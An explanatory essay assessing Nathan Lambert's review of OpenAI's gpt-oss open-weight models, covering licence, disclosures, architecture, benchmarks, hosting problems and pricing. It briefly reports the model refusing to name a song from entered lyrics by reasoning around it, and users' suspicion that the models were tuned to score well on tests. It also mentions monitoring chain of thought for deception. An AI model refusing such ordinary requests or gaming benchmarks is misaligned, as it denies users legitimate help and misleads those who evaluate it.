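# Nathan Lambert's Assessment of OpenAI's gpt-oss Models

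## The release, its licence and what OpenAI held back

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two language models that anyone can download and run, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its last such release was GPT-2, in 2019. Both new models handle only text, and both are reasoning models, which write out their working in ordinary prose (a chain of thought) before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model runs on one data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller needs 16 gigabytes, about what a decent laptop has.

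Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, published *gpt-oss: OpenAI validates the open ecosystem (finally)* (2025) the same day in his newsletter, Interconnects. Its main point was, in his words, "how much OpenAI has changed". A company that sells access to its models had given away one good enough to undercut some of its own products. Lambert thought this change mattered more than the models' scores, and he warned readers that he was not offering a detailed performance review. VentureBeat quoted him the next day calling the release "a phenomenal step for the open ecosystem". Because his thesis is about OpenAI's conduct, readers can test much of it against the licence OpenAI chose and the files it did and did not publish.

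Lambert is also an interested party. In August 2025 he was leading post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant) for Olmo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. He had joined Ai2 in October 2023 from Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open models, as he recounts in *Farewell Ai2* (2026). On 4 August, one day before OpenAI's release, he launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models). An earlier version of the idea appeared on Interconnects in July as "The American DeepSeek Project". The ATOM Project's premise is that the United States has lost its lead in open models and needs several laboratories, each with 10,000 or more advanced processors, to regain it.

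Lambert had a reason to find fault with OpenAI's models because his team built competing ones. As a campaigner for American open models, he also had a reason to welcome a release from the best-known American laboratory, and then to say that it was not enough. He has been open about the first interest. When he recommended permissively licensed Western models in May 2025, in a passage that Willison reproduced on his weblog, he put Olmo at the head of the list and added "of course, I'm biased". He left Ai2 in 2026 and now directs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open research on frontier AI. The disclosures in Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience* include paid advisory work for Mercor and for Arcee AI, a company that trains open models, which began in June 2026, well after the gpt-oss post.

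### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages through 2019, at first withholding the largest version because it feared misuse. It stopped publishing its language models with GPT-3 in 2020 and sold access to them instead. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers through an API, a programming interface, and paid by the token, a word or piece of a word. OpenAI still published other kinds of models, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, but it did not publish any of the language models behind ChatGPT.

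The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks this ended because of competition. OpenAI had closed its models, saying they were too dangerous to publish. Then Meta, and later several Chinese companies, published very good ones anyway, and Altman began to suspect that "relevance might be more important than principles". The strongest pressure came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best.

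Within two weeks, someone in a Reddit Q&A asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about releasing weights. Altman replied that he personally thought the company had "been on the wrong side of history here". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was "not our current highest priority" (Willison, 2025). People often repeat the first remark, usually without the rest of his answer.

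It quickly became a higher priority. At the end of March, Altman promised a "powerful new open-weight language model with reasoning" within a few months. Fast Company's *An OpenAI ‘open’ model shows how much the company—and AI—has changed* treated the promise as a major shift, and Tech Brew's *OpenAI is rethinking its open-weights strategy* (2025) connected it with DeepSeek's success and Meta's new Llama 4 models. Altman then postponed the release twice, asking for more time in June and saying in July that OpenAI needed to run further safety tests. OpenAI released the models two days before GPT-5, its next flagship.

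### Open weights and open source

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion of them. Anyone with the weights and a program to run them has a working model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else its maker keeps secret. In Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*, Benjamin Lee, a professor of engineering and computer science at the University of Pennsylvania, said that people can use such a model as it is or adjust its weights for a particular application. Engadget placed open-weight models "somewhere in the middle" between black-box commercial models and open-source systems that others can modify completely.

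Lambert reserves "open-source" for models released with enough of their data, code and methods for other people to study and rebuild them. His usual example is Olmo, because Ai2 publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished weights.

Three more terms matter for judging what OpenAI released. A base model is the result of pretraining, in which developers train a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It continues a passage well but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning is further training of a released model for a new purpose, such as answering questions about one company's products. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

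### The licence

OpenAI released the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence from 2004 that lets anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the work without paying. A company that fine-tunes gpt-oss on its own records can keep the result private or charge for it. In its model catalogue entry, *gpt-oss-20b*, Microsoft advertises this as freedom from "copyleft restrictions or patent risk". Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same open terms, and Apache 2.0 has no such rule. The patent claim is too generous, because the licence cannot protect users from a third company that holds its own patent. It covers only the relevant patents of those who contributed to the work, and users lose that patent grant if they sue over patents in the work.

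The conditions of Apache 2.0 apply mainly to people who redistribute the work. They must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files they have changed. Someone who only runs the model on a private server has almost no obligations.

The freedom to distil was a large part of the attraction for Lambert, who listed it first among the permitted uses. Apache 2.0 has no clause about what users do with a model's outputs. In *The distillation panic* in May 2026, Lambert explained that the terms for API models generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing language models, though the companies have seldom enforced this. A start-up can train its own model on gpt-oss's solutions to a million mathematics problems, then sell that model, without entering the grey area created by API terms.

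Lambert described the models as "free of downstream restrictions". Taken literally, that is wrong, because Apache 2.0's notice conditions apply downstream. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also states in its introduction that the models are available under Apache 2.0 "and our gpt-oss usage policy", and OpenAI's help pages describe the rights in the licence, including commercial use, as "subject to" that policy. AI companies' usage policies normally contain many prohibitions, so this looks at first like a serious qualification.

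The usage policy is two sentences long. *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*, a small correction by dkundel-openai and Enes, shows the full text. It fixed the smaller model's copy, which had named the larger model. The policy's first sentence states OpenAI's aim that people use its tools safely, responsibly and democratically while keeping as much control as possible. The second contains the only obligation: "you agree to comply with all applicable law". The policy does not list forbidden industries, limit the size of the user or bar competition with OpenAI. Lambert's phrase is very nearly right as a description of what a developer may do with the models, although the policy does turn users' existing duty to obey the law into a promise to OpenAI.

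The Apache 2.0 licence looks even better beside Meta's terms for its Llama models, until then the main American choice. Any company with more than 700 million monthly users must request a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Meta also prohibits certain uses, and developers who distribute a model trained on Llama's outputs must begin its name with "Llama". DeepSeek, by contrast, released R1 under the MIT licence, which is even shorter than Apache 2.0 and requires little beyond keeping the notice. It also explicitly allowed users to distil the model. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected (unrelated to Lambert's similarly named one), saw the resemblance immediately and wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had "paved the way for gpt-oss".

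So OpenAI adopted licence terms that were already normal among Chinese developers but rare among the big American ones. Lambert had explained in May 2025 why this would matter commercially. Many companies would not use Chinese models because of their origin, and IT departments might well reject Llama and Google's Gemma too because their licences were restrictive. An OpenAI model under Apache 2.0 avoids both objections.

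### What the release revealed

Lambert argued that OpenAI had shown more of its technical stack than in any earlier release. His main evidence was that users can read gpt-oss's raw chain of thought, whereas OpenAI had shown them only summaries of the reasoning from its reasoning models in the API. OpenAI reports that it did not train directly on the contents of the chain, in the hope that researchers can monitor it for signs of deception or misuse.

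A demonstration in OpenAI's announcement shows what the model's chain of thought is like. A developer's instruction forbids the model ever to say "5" and tells it to use a decimal between 4 and 5 if it has to. When a user asks it to count to five, the model writes the forbidden number repeatedly in its chain of thought while it works out what to do, then counts to four in its answer and finishes with "about 4.9". OpenAI says the model follows such instructions robustly in its answers but often breaks them in its reasoning, which is why it advises developers not to show the reasoning to users. The reasoning is also valuable training material for competitors, so OpenAI gave up an advantage by exposing it.

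The other disclosures on Lambert's list are more technical. OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system's instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. OpenAI controls parts of that hierarchy in the API, but researchers who have the weights can write the instructions at every level and see which ones the model follows. Harmony is the prompt format that marks who is speaking and separates reasoning, tool use and final answers. OpenAI practically had to publish it, because the models do not work properly without it, according to the instructions in the company's *gpt-oss* repository. Users can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high with one sentence, as they could in the API, to trade speed for accuracy. Outsiders could also study how OpenAI trains a model to call tools such as a web browser in the middle of its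 reasoning, a skill the company first showed in its proprietary o3.

### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI did not publish the training data, the training code or the base models, as Lambert had expected. He added that there was no technical report either, though the model card covers part of the same ground. In it OpenAI describes the architecture, gives the parameter counts, identifies the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and reports a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 processors for the larger model. Much of the rest of the card concerns safety tests.

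OpenAI is vague about the data. It describes a mostly English, text-only collection with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and says only that post-training resembled the process used for o4-mini, a proprietary model. It disclosed more about GPT-2's data in 2019. OpenAI withheld that dataset too, but explained that it had collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three, and other people used the same method to build their own versions. The description of the gpt-oss data doesn't give enough detail for anyone to do the same. Lambert's claim that this release revealed more than any before it therefore holds for the workings of a modern reasoning model but not for the data.

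The missing base models trouble researchers most. OpenAI released only the finished models, so no one can test their own post-training against OpenAI's from the same starting point. Lambert and his colleagues at Ai2 did this with Meta's Llama 3 in 2024, when they built Tülu 3 by taking the base model and trying to beat Meta's post-training. Lambert thought gpt-oss was awkward for research in any case, and said that academics and tinkerers do best with small base models of one to seven billion parameters.

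On the day of the release, Fortune (2025) reported that experts considered the models "hardly 'open'" and that OpenAI was withholding the architecture, routing mechanisms, training data and methods. That list describes the company's most advanced systems, especially GPT-5. Anyone who downloads the gpt-oss weights also gets the architecture and routing. Within days, Sebastian Raschka had read through the code and compared the design with that of GPT-2 in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*. Fortune's experts were right about the training data and methods, and they agree with Lambert on this. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models part by part, likewise records the Apache licence as covering the "model weights only". Engadget suggested that OpenAI had a commercial motive for withholding the data and code, since a rival could use them to reverse-engineer its technology.

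### The name

"OSS" usually stands for open-source software, and Lambert disliked seeing it on these models, calling the name "a mixture of cringe, confusion-inducing, and still useful for their marketing goals". OpenAI's announcement calls the models "open-weight" throughout, but a companion policy statement counts the release as part of the company's history of "releasing open source models".

Simon Willison, the software developer whose weblog preserved Altman's remark, was happier. In *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, Willison (2025) welcomed "proper open source licenses" on the day of the release. He and Lambert do not really disagree, because Willison called the licence "open source", which is accurate, and the models "open weight". The name gpt-oss applies "open source" to the models, and a buyer who doesn't know the distinction will assume they are open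 source.

Lambert concluded that OpenAI wanted to attract that buyer. The name was bound to annoy people who care about the definition of open source, so he inferred that it was meant for businesses that wanted to try "an open source AI model" and would now find one from the most famous company in the field. The name is weak evidence of a strategy, but other evidence supports his view. OpenAI's early partners included the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake, and the uses it mentions are hosting models in-house for data security and fine-tuning them on specialised data. In April, Fortune (2025) had already described customers that an API cannot serve, such as a bank unwilling to send client records to an outside cloud, or a manufacturer whose factory machines have no internet connection.

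OpenAI did leave the chain of thought untouched partly to help researchers, and it offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in the models. The missing base models are not conclusive evidence either, since a base model has had no training in refusing dangerous requests and OpenAI may have kept them back for that reason. Lambert's inference is still likelier, because the release as a whole suits companies building products much better than labs testing training methods. He nonetheless gave OpenAI "a very strong grade" and said it could win over researchers by accepting more risk, making the models easier to modify, and perhaps publishing the base models of these two.

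## How good and how usable the models were

Lambert found the design of the gpt-oss models ordinary when he looked at it on release day. He left four things for outsiders to test: the effect of the four-bit number format, whether people could fine-tune the models for useful work, whether tool use would work outside OpenAI's own systems, and whether anyone else could get the same scores. Several people have since done that testing, and some apparent weaknesses in August 2025 turned out to be the result of faulty installation.

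### How a mixture of experts works

Language models process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens, and a large block of weights then transforms the result. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token goes through the whole block. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

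The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 128 experts in each. According to OpenAI's model card, a small component in every layer, the router, scores each expert for the current token, and the four experts with the highest scores process it. The layer turns those four scores into proportions that add up to one, mixes the four outputs in those proportions and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. The smaller model works the same way, with 24 layers and 32 experts in each.

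A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for any one token. In gpt-oss-120b, the experts hold 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters, but each token uses only 4 of the 128 experts, or 3.58 billion parameters. Attention adds 0.96 billion and the final step that picks the next token adds about 0.58 billion, for a total of just over 5.1 billion. A computer therefore does roughly as much arithmetic as it would for a 5-billion-parameter dense model, but it must hold all 117 billion parameters in memory because the next token may need different experts.

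Lambert wrote that this kind of sparsity was "totally king right now" and that gpt-oss fitted the pattern. The shares are easy to work out:

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Total parameters (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 | 117 | 4.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 | 21 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 | 671 | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 | about 1,000 | 3.2% |
| Qwen's small model | 3 | 30 | 10% |

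Lambert is right about the sparsity of the larger model, which falls between DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. His post once mistakenly gives its total as 121 billion parameters, but that figure would lower its share of active parameters only to 4.2%. He understated the difference when he called the smaller model "a bit less sparse" than Qwen's, since its active share is 1.7 times as large.

Lambert also described the recent sparse models as inspired by DeepSeek's architecture. That influence is harder to show for gpt-oss, which OpenAI presents as a development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The design follows GPT-3 in alternating full attention with attention to a narrow window, here 128 tokens. Raschka saw "nothing novel or unusual at first glance" in the architecture. He guessed that laboratories end up with similar designs because employees move between them and because nobody has found anything better than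 the transformer, the basic design they all share.

### Four bits per weight

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that size, 117 billion parameters take up 234 gigabytes, about three times the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip. The MXFP4 format gives each weight only four bits, enough for 16 different values, and gives every block of 32 weights a shared eight-bit scale. The scale adds a quarter of a bit per weight, for a total of 4.25 bits.

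OpenAI uses MXFP4 only for the experts. The experts' 114.7 billion weights take up about 61 gigabytes, and the other 2.1 billion weights add about 4 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The 65-gigabyte total matches the size of the file OpenAI published, and leaves about 15 gigabytes of the chip's memory for the text the model is working on.

The same arithmetic gives nearly 14 gigabytes for the smaller model, which fits tightly in the 16 gigabytes OpenAI advertised. In October 2025 Willison shared a video of the model running on an Android phone. But a coding agent may need to keep 128,000 tokens or more in context, and the stored results of processing them also take memory. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, concludes that 16 gigabytes is not enough for that kind of work.

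Lambert worried that the format might mainly help people with the newest hardware, cause trouble with some versions of the supporting software, or make the public models behave differently from the ones OpenAI had trained. According to the model card, OpenAI did the post-training with the experts already in MXFP4, so the models learned to reason with the rounding in place, which largely resolves the last worry. Outsiders still cannot measure how much the rounding hurt performance, because OpenAI published no higher-precision version to compare. The software trouble did occur. In October 2025, Lambert and Florian Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, attributed the models' difficult start to two causes, the new format and complex tool use.

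### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI compared the models with o3-mini and o4-mini, two of its own API models. These are its figures, in per cent, with gpt-oss at high reasoning effort:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 80.1 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 90.0 | 85.3 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 62.4 | 60.7 | 49.3 | 68.1 |
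| Tau-bench Retail (customer service with tools) | 67.8 | 54.8 | 57.6 | 65.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 16.8 | 6.7 | not given | 23.4 |

OpenAI claimed that the larger model reached "near-parity" with o4-mini on core reasoning. That is fair for science questions, but the model trails o4-mini by almost six points on software repair. It scored 57.6% on HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, compared with 50.1% for o4-mini.

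The models' bad result was on SimpleQA. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of the questions incorrectly and gpt-oss-20b 91%, so both guessed far more often than they declined to answer. OpenAI said it expected this because smaller models contain fewer facts and tend to hallucinate more, and pointed out that a model with a search tool can look things up.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, placed gpt-oss-120b ahead of o3-mini but behind o4-mini, in an assessment Willison quoted the day after the release. It was the best American open-weight model, but two much larger Chinese models scored higher on the company's index, DeepSeek R1 with 59 and Qwen3 235B with 64. Lambert's description of gpt-oss as "at the frontier of current open model performance" is accurate for a model of its size but a little generous when larger models are included.

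These results are from 2025, and newer open models have passed them. By February 2026 Alibaba was reporting 72.4% on SWE-bench Verified for Qwen3.5 27B, which runs on a consumer PC. *2025 Open Models Year in Review* (Brand and Lambert, 2025) had already put only three developers in its top group, all Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team. In late 2026 the best open models are still Chinese and are some months behind the best closed ones.

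### Fine-tuning for useful work

Lambert doubted that gpt-oss would be easy to adapt. OpenAI had been studying how to stop people from removing a model's safety training through fine-tuning, and he wondered whether its precautions would also get in the way of legitimate changes. The community's fine-tuning software was also built around Llama and Qwen, and people had already had trouble with Google's Gemma models, partly because they handle attention differently. OpenAI also didn't release the base models, so everyone has to start from a finished reasoning model.

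The four-bit weights also make the models harder to fine-tune. Fine-tuning makes very small adjustments to the weights, and a four-bit weight, which has only 16 possible values, cannot record most of them. NVIDIA recommends fine-tuning a high-precision copy first, then converting it to four bits and training it again, gently, so that it adjusts to the rounding. NVIDIA found that skipping the first round of training gave lower accuracy.

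Fine-tuning works, but NVIDIA's recipe gives up the memory saving during the first round. NVIDIA sells the chips, and its recipe is better evidence that the method works than that many people will find it worthwhile. OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning, part of its safety testing, also showed that the models can be trained further, though few outsiders have OpenAI's equipment. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#13)*, warned on 11 August that gpt-oss could not simply replace Llama or Qwen in a typical set-up.

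### Tools outside OpenAI's systems

Lambert wrote in his release-day post that "open model tool use is a mess". A company that serves its own model can train and run it with the same search engine. Lambert explained in September 2025 that he would probably train a model at Ai2 with one search engine too, but then release it to people who use many different ones. An early tester had told him that gpt-oss was calling tools from its training that the user had not supplied. He expected this problem to slow adoption but thought it was solvable, and that it might let people work out which tools OpenAI used in training.

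In public logs from SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b had called apply_patch, OpenAI's own tool for editing files, 860 times. The testing software had no such tool, so the calls failed and looked like hallucinations. When Mavrin supplied a copy of the tool from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the failure disappeared.

To find the other tools, Mavrin gave the model 651 snippets of reasoning from old logs, with no tools defined, and recorded what it tried to call. Asking the model directly was much less reliable, as it named more than 170 tools in one family, most of them invented. Mavrin checked the names against the actual calls and confirmed four tools in that family, for listing folders, searching, opening files and editing them. There was also a separate tool for running commands.

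The placement of the tool descriptions also mattered. OpenAI's guide puts them in the developer message, but the model still failed to call the tools reliably with that setup. When Mavrin moved the descriptions to the system message, which ranks higher, the model used the folder-listing tool on 99% of suitable prompts, compared with 29% when no tools were defined. It still opened files in only 21% of the cases meant to prompt it to do so.

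The Harmony format caused further trouble. Hosting software generally translates Harmony into the more common format that applications expect, and Mavrin argues that this can lose information. Mavrin therefore wrote an agent program that uses Harmony throughout, and concludes that the software around the model was at fault, not the model. That seems half right to me, since a model that depends so heavily on its training tools is also less adaptable than its scores suggest.

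### Reproducing the scores

Most people who use a large open model rent it from a hosting company, and in August 2025 the results differed between hosts. Durner's *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released* quotes a warning from Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, that "performance and correctness can vary a bit across providers".

The performance of gpt-oss-120b varied considerably between hosts. Artificial Analysis gave the model the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, 32 times through each of eleven hosts. Willison (2025) reported the results in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Six hosts each had a median score of 93.3%, close to the 92.5% that OpenAI reported without tools. Microsoft's Azure got 80%, and CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models, got 36.7%.

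Microsoft quickly traced Azure's fault to an old version of the serving software, which ignored the setting for reasoning effort and ran every request at medium. OpenAI's own score at medium effort is 80.0%, the same as Azure had been getting. By 20 August Azure had reached 93.3%, while Amazon was still at 80%. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that Amazon's service had also trailed the best host by 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond, and that the reported accuracies later rose. OpenAI published a compatibility test so that hosts could check their installations.

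In *Is GPT-OSS Good?*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both gpt-oss models and six others on ten benchmarks. They placed gpt-oss in the middle tier and found its Chinese very poor. The smaller model often beat the larger one, and they suggested that the larger model's design or training was flawed. Their test settings are a likelier explanation. They generally limited answers to 2,000 tokens, whereas OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b uses more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning on an average AIME problem. They also used lower sampling temperatures than OpenAI recommends and added a repetition penalty.

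Bi and colleagues measured MMLU scores of 69% for the smaller model and 66% for the larger, while OpenAI reported 85% and 90%. On C-Eval, a Chinese test with four options per question, the larger model got 20%, worse than guessing. OpenAI reports 83.6% for the same model on a Chinese translation of MMLU. Bi and colleagues also recorded zeros for Meta's Llama 4 Scout on three benchmarks, including a basic programming test, and attributed them to safety filters. These results suggest a problem with the testing software, so their ranking deserves little weight.

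The scores with tools took much longer to confirm, because OpenAI had not fully described the tools or the program that ran them. On the public SWE-bench leaderboard gpt-oss-120b had only 26%, against OpenAI's 62.4%. Mavrin published what appears to be the first independent reproduction in April 2026, eight months after the release, using the recovered tools and the Harmony agent:

| Test, gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Mavrin |
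|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The match is very close, though in the high-effort run Mavrin restarted attempts that hit the length limit until they produced an answer. Mavrin did not run the larger model, so the explanation for its 36-point gap is a plausible extrapolation. To answer Lambert's question, outsiders could reproduce the scores, but an ordinary user with a standard coding tool would probably not have seen them.

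### Mowshowitz's criticism and the later verdicts

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was much less impressed than Lambert. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, published in August 2025 just after GPT-5 came out, he accepted that the models were "clearly good" at the kinds of reasoning OpenAI had aimed for, but doubted they were much use for anything else.

He based his case largely on reports he collected from users. Several said the models knew very little. One noted that the smaller model scored 6.7% on SimpleQA, while Gemma and Mistral models of similar size scored 10 to 12%, and believed that most of its correct answers were about science and academic subjects. Others suspected that OpenAI had trained the models mainly on synthetic text, perhaps to avoid copyright trouble, and had "benchmaxxed" them, or tuned them to do well on published tests. One user said that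 even the larger model sometimes did worse on private tests than Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters.

People also complained about tools and refusals. One man entered lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" and could not get the model to name the song. Its reasoning went through other songs to avoid the right one. Mowshowitz also asked who would choose gpt-oss when Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 were better and reasonably cheap. He thought the main use might be distillation into Chinese models. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* pointed out that Chinese labs already distilled their own large reasoning models.

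Mowshowitz did include favourable reports, including one from a programmer who found gpt-oss-120b smarter than Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. He also warned that bad installations might be distorting opinion. He cited Håvard Ihle, who tested the models on the WeirdML benchmark and saw the larger one's score rise from 35.5% to 40.2% after a change of host.

That warning was justified, because faulty hosting accounts for some of the mediocre scores, and missing tools and badly translated messages account for much of the trouble with tool use. The suspicion of benchmaxxing is harder to settle. Mavrin's results show that the smaller model can do what OpenAI reported, but a model with genuine scores can still be narrow. Changing hosts would not fix the refusals over song lyrics, because they came from the model's own reasoning.

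The complaint that the models lacked knowledge, which OpenAI's SimpleQA figures already supported, persisted. On 11 August Lambert and Brand described gpt-oss-20b as "a reasoning engine with limited world knowledge" that, with the right tools, suited the sort of work people gave o4-mini. They added that it was worse in other languages than its scores had led them to expect. OpenAI's multilingual test is a translated version of MMLU, so it measures whether a model can answer exam questions in a language but gives little indication of how well it writes. Even on this test, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3% over 14 languages, against 85.2% for o4-mini, and scored only 62.4% in Yoruba.

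By 18 October Lambert and Brand reported strong use of both sizes and very good feedback from the community, which weakened Mowshowitz's doubt about whether people would use the models. They now thought OpenAI's models supported more complex tools than those of other open developers, although tool support had caused a lot of trouble in August.

In their December review, Brand and Lambert named gpt-oss a runner-up among the year's open models, behind DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. They called it "the driving force behind many agentic apps", programs in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. It was still weak in general knowledge and in languages other than English, and needed "very specific settings and setups" to outperform the alternatives. They listed OpenAI among the "specialists", organisations that had trained few open models or worked in a niche. Lambert's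 employer, Ai2, was in the same group.

In April 2026, Mavrin still considered the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, the best compromise between published scores and efficiency for people who run a coding model on their own computer. Qwen3.5 27B scored higher, but it is a dense model that uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, while gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion.

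## OpenAI's motives and the risk of releasing weights

Lambert wrote that OpenAI had begun "a scorched earth policy on the API market", meaning that it was giving away a model good enough to ruin the market for cheap API models, including its own. He named o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Google's Gemini Flash and DeepSeek R1 as models that would now have to compete with gpt-oss.

### The "scorched earth" argument

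The argument has four premises: businesses trust OpenAI's name, the licence lets them do what they like, the model is nearly as good as o4-mini, and it costs at least ten times less to run. Lambert admitted that companies adopt open models more slowly than API models because they have to test and configure the open ones, but he expected this one to spread about as fast as an open model can.

There is little to dispute about the Apache 2.0 licence, but OpenAI's brand is a more complicated advantage. Evans agreed that OpenAI was now the obvious choice for companies that found Llama too weak and could not use Chinese models, provided they trusted it "not to change course again". Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor quoted by VentureBeat, could not see what incentive OpenAI had to keep the models updated. gpt-oss comes close to o4-mini in reasoning but is worse at repairing software and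 recalling facts, so it could replace o4-mini for only some tasks.

The cost premise is the easiest to check. Suppose a company sends o4-mini 100 million tokens a month and gets 20 million back. At $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, it pays $110 plus $88, or $198 in total. If Lambert was right about cost, gpt-oss should do the same work for less than $20.

The table shows the bill for several models. The prices of OpenAI's and Google's own models date from August 2025 and come mostly from Lambert's post on GPT-5. The hosts' prices for gpt-oss-120b come from a 2026 comparison by LLM Reference, a model catalogue.

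| Model and seller | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, OpenAI | $1.10 | $4.40 | $198.00 |
| GPT-5, OpenAI | $1.25 | $10.00 | $325.00 |
| GPT-5 mini, OpenAI | $0.25 | $2.00 | $65.00 |
| GPT-5 nano, OpenAI | $0.05 | $0.40 | $13.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google | $0.30 | $2.50 | $80.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Google | $0.10 | $0.40 | $18.00 |
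| gpt-oss-120b, Cloudflare | $0.35 | $0.75 | $50.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Together AI or Fireworks | $0.15 | $0.60 | $27.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Google Vertex AI | $0.09 | $0.36 | $16.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenRouter | $0.04 | $0.17 | $7.40 |

gpt-oss-120b is cheaper than o4-mini by a factor that ranges from four at Cloudflare to nearly 27 at OpenRouter. Together AI and Fireworks charge 7.3 times less than OpenAI did for o4-mini, and Princeton University's leaderboard page *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)* lists the same price as these two providers. These figures assume that both models use the same number of tokens. Customers pay for reasoning tokens as well as the answer, so a model that uses more of them loses part of its price advantage.

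Lambert was estimating the cost of serving the model, though, and hosts charge more than that. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis measures this cost directly. Its *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* puts it at about five cents per million tokens on Nvidia's H100, and its *Cheapest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* puts it at 1.1 cents on the newer B200. Lambert's "at least 10x less" was therefore very cautious, although it compares a host's cost with OpenAI's price, which presumably included a good margin.

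The table also shows a weakness in the argument. Google was already selling Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for a third less than Together AI charged for gpt-oss. The open model may have been better value for reasoning, but it couldn't make a cheaper API model obsolete on cost. It was a much greater threat to models priced like o4-mini.

### Why OpenAI did it

Lambert offered two main explanations for the release. OpenAI could be trying to make API models obsolete on cost just before launching GPT-5, which it hoped would win the top of the market. Or it could have realised that its models no longer set it apart, because it had ChatGPT, which would soon pass a billion weekly users. He also mentioned politics, but thought OpenAI generally acted only when doing so directly served the company.

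GPT-5 came out two days later, and its prices only partly fit the idea of a plan built around it. The main model was cheaper than Claude Sonnet and matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on price, as one would expect from a company trying to win the top of the market. But OpenAI also released GPT-5 nano at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, which undercut most hosts of its own open model. OpenAI would be unlikely to launch a new product at the cheap end of the market if it had just made that end unprofitable.

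The prices also show that OpenAI gave up less by releasing a model similar in quality to o4-mini than the phrase "scorched earth" suggests, and less than rivals with a mid-priced model stood to lose. OpenAI was about to undercut o4-mini anyway. GPT-5 mini did the work in the example for $65, a third of the o4-mini bill, and Lambert thought the small GPT-5 models were clearly better than o4-mini.

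The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI postponed the open model twice and so cannot have planned all along to release it two days before GPT-5.

The explanation based on ChatGPT has more support. On the day of the release, Altman said in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz that most people would want "a convenient service like ChatGPT". At the end of September, OpenAI added a checkout to ChatGPT and began charging merchants a small fee on purchases. Lambert wrote then that OpenAI had no competitor with comparable reach, and that the value could lie more in applications than in models. OpenAI can earn the fee regardless of the price of tokens.

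Even so, OpenAI treated its models as valuable. It released the weights of a model roughly equal to o4-mini but not those of GPT-5, and it told customers who wanted images, built-in tools or close integration with its platform to stay with the API. The ChatGPT explanation works for small text models, which OpenAI could give away with little loss, but not for its best ones.

OpenAI itself gave more generous reasons for the release. It described open models as a complement to its hosted ones and said they would help emerging markets and smaller organisations that could not afford proprietary models. It also mentioned safety research and the spread of American-built AI. Altman added privacy and people's right to control and modify their own AI. These reasons are plausible, and the licence is consistent with them, but most of them were just as good in 2022, so they do not explain why OpenAI changed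 its mind in 2025.

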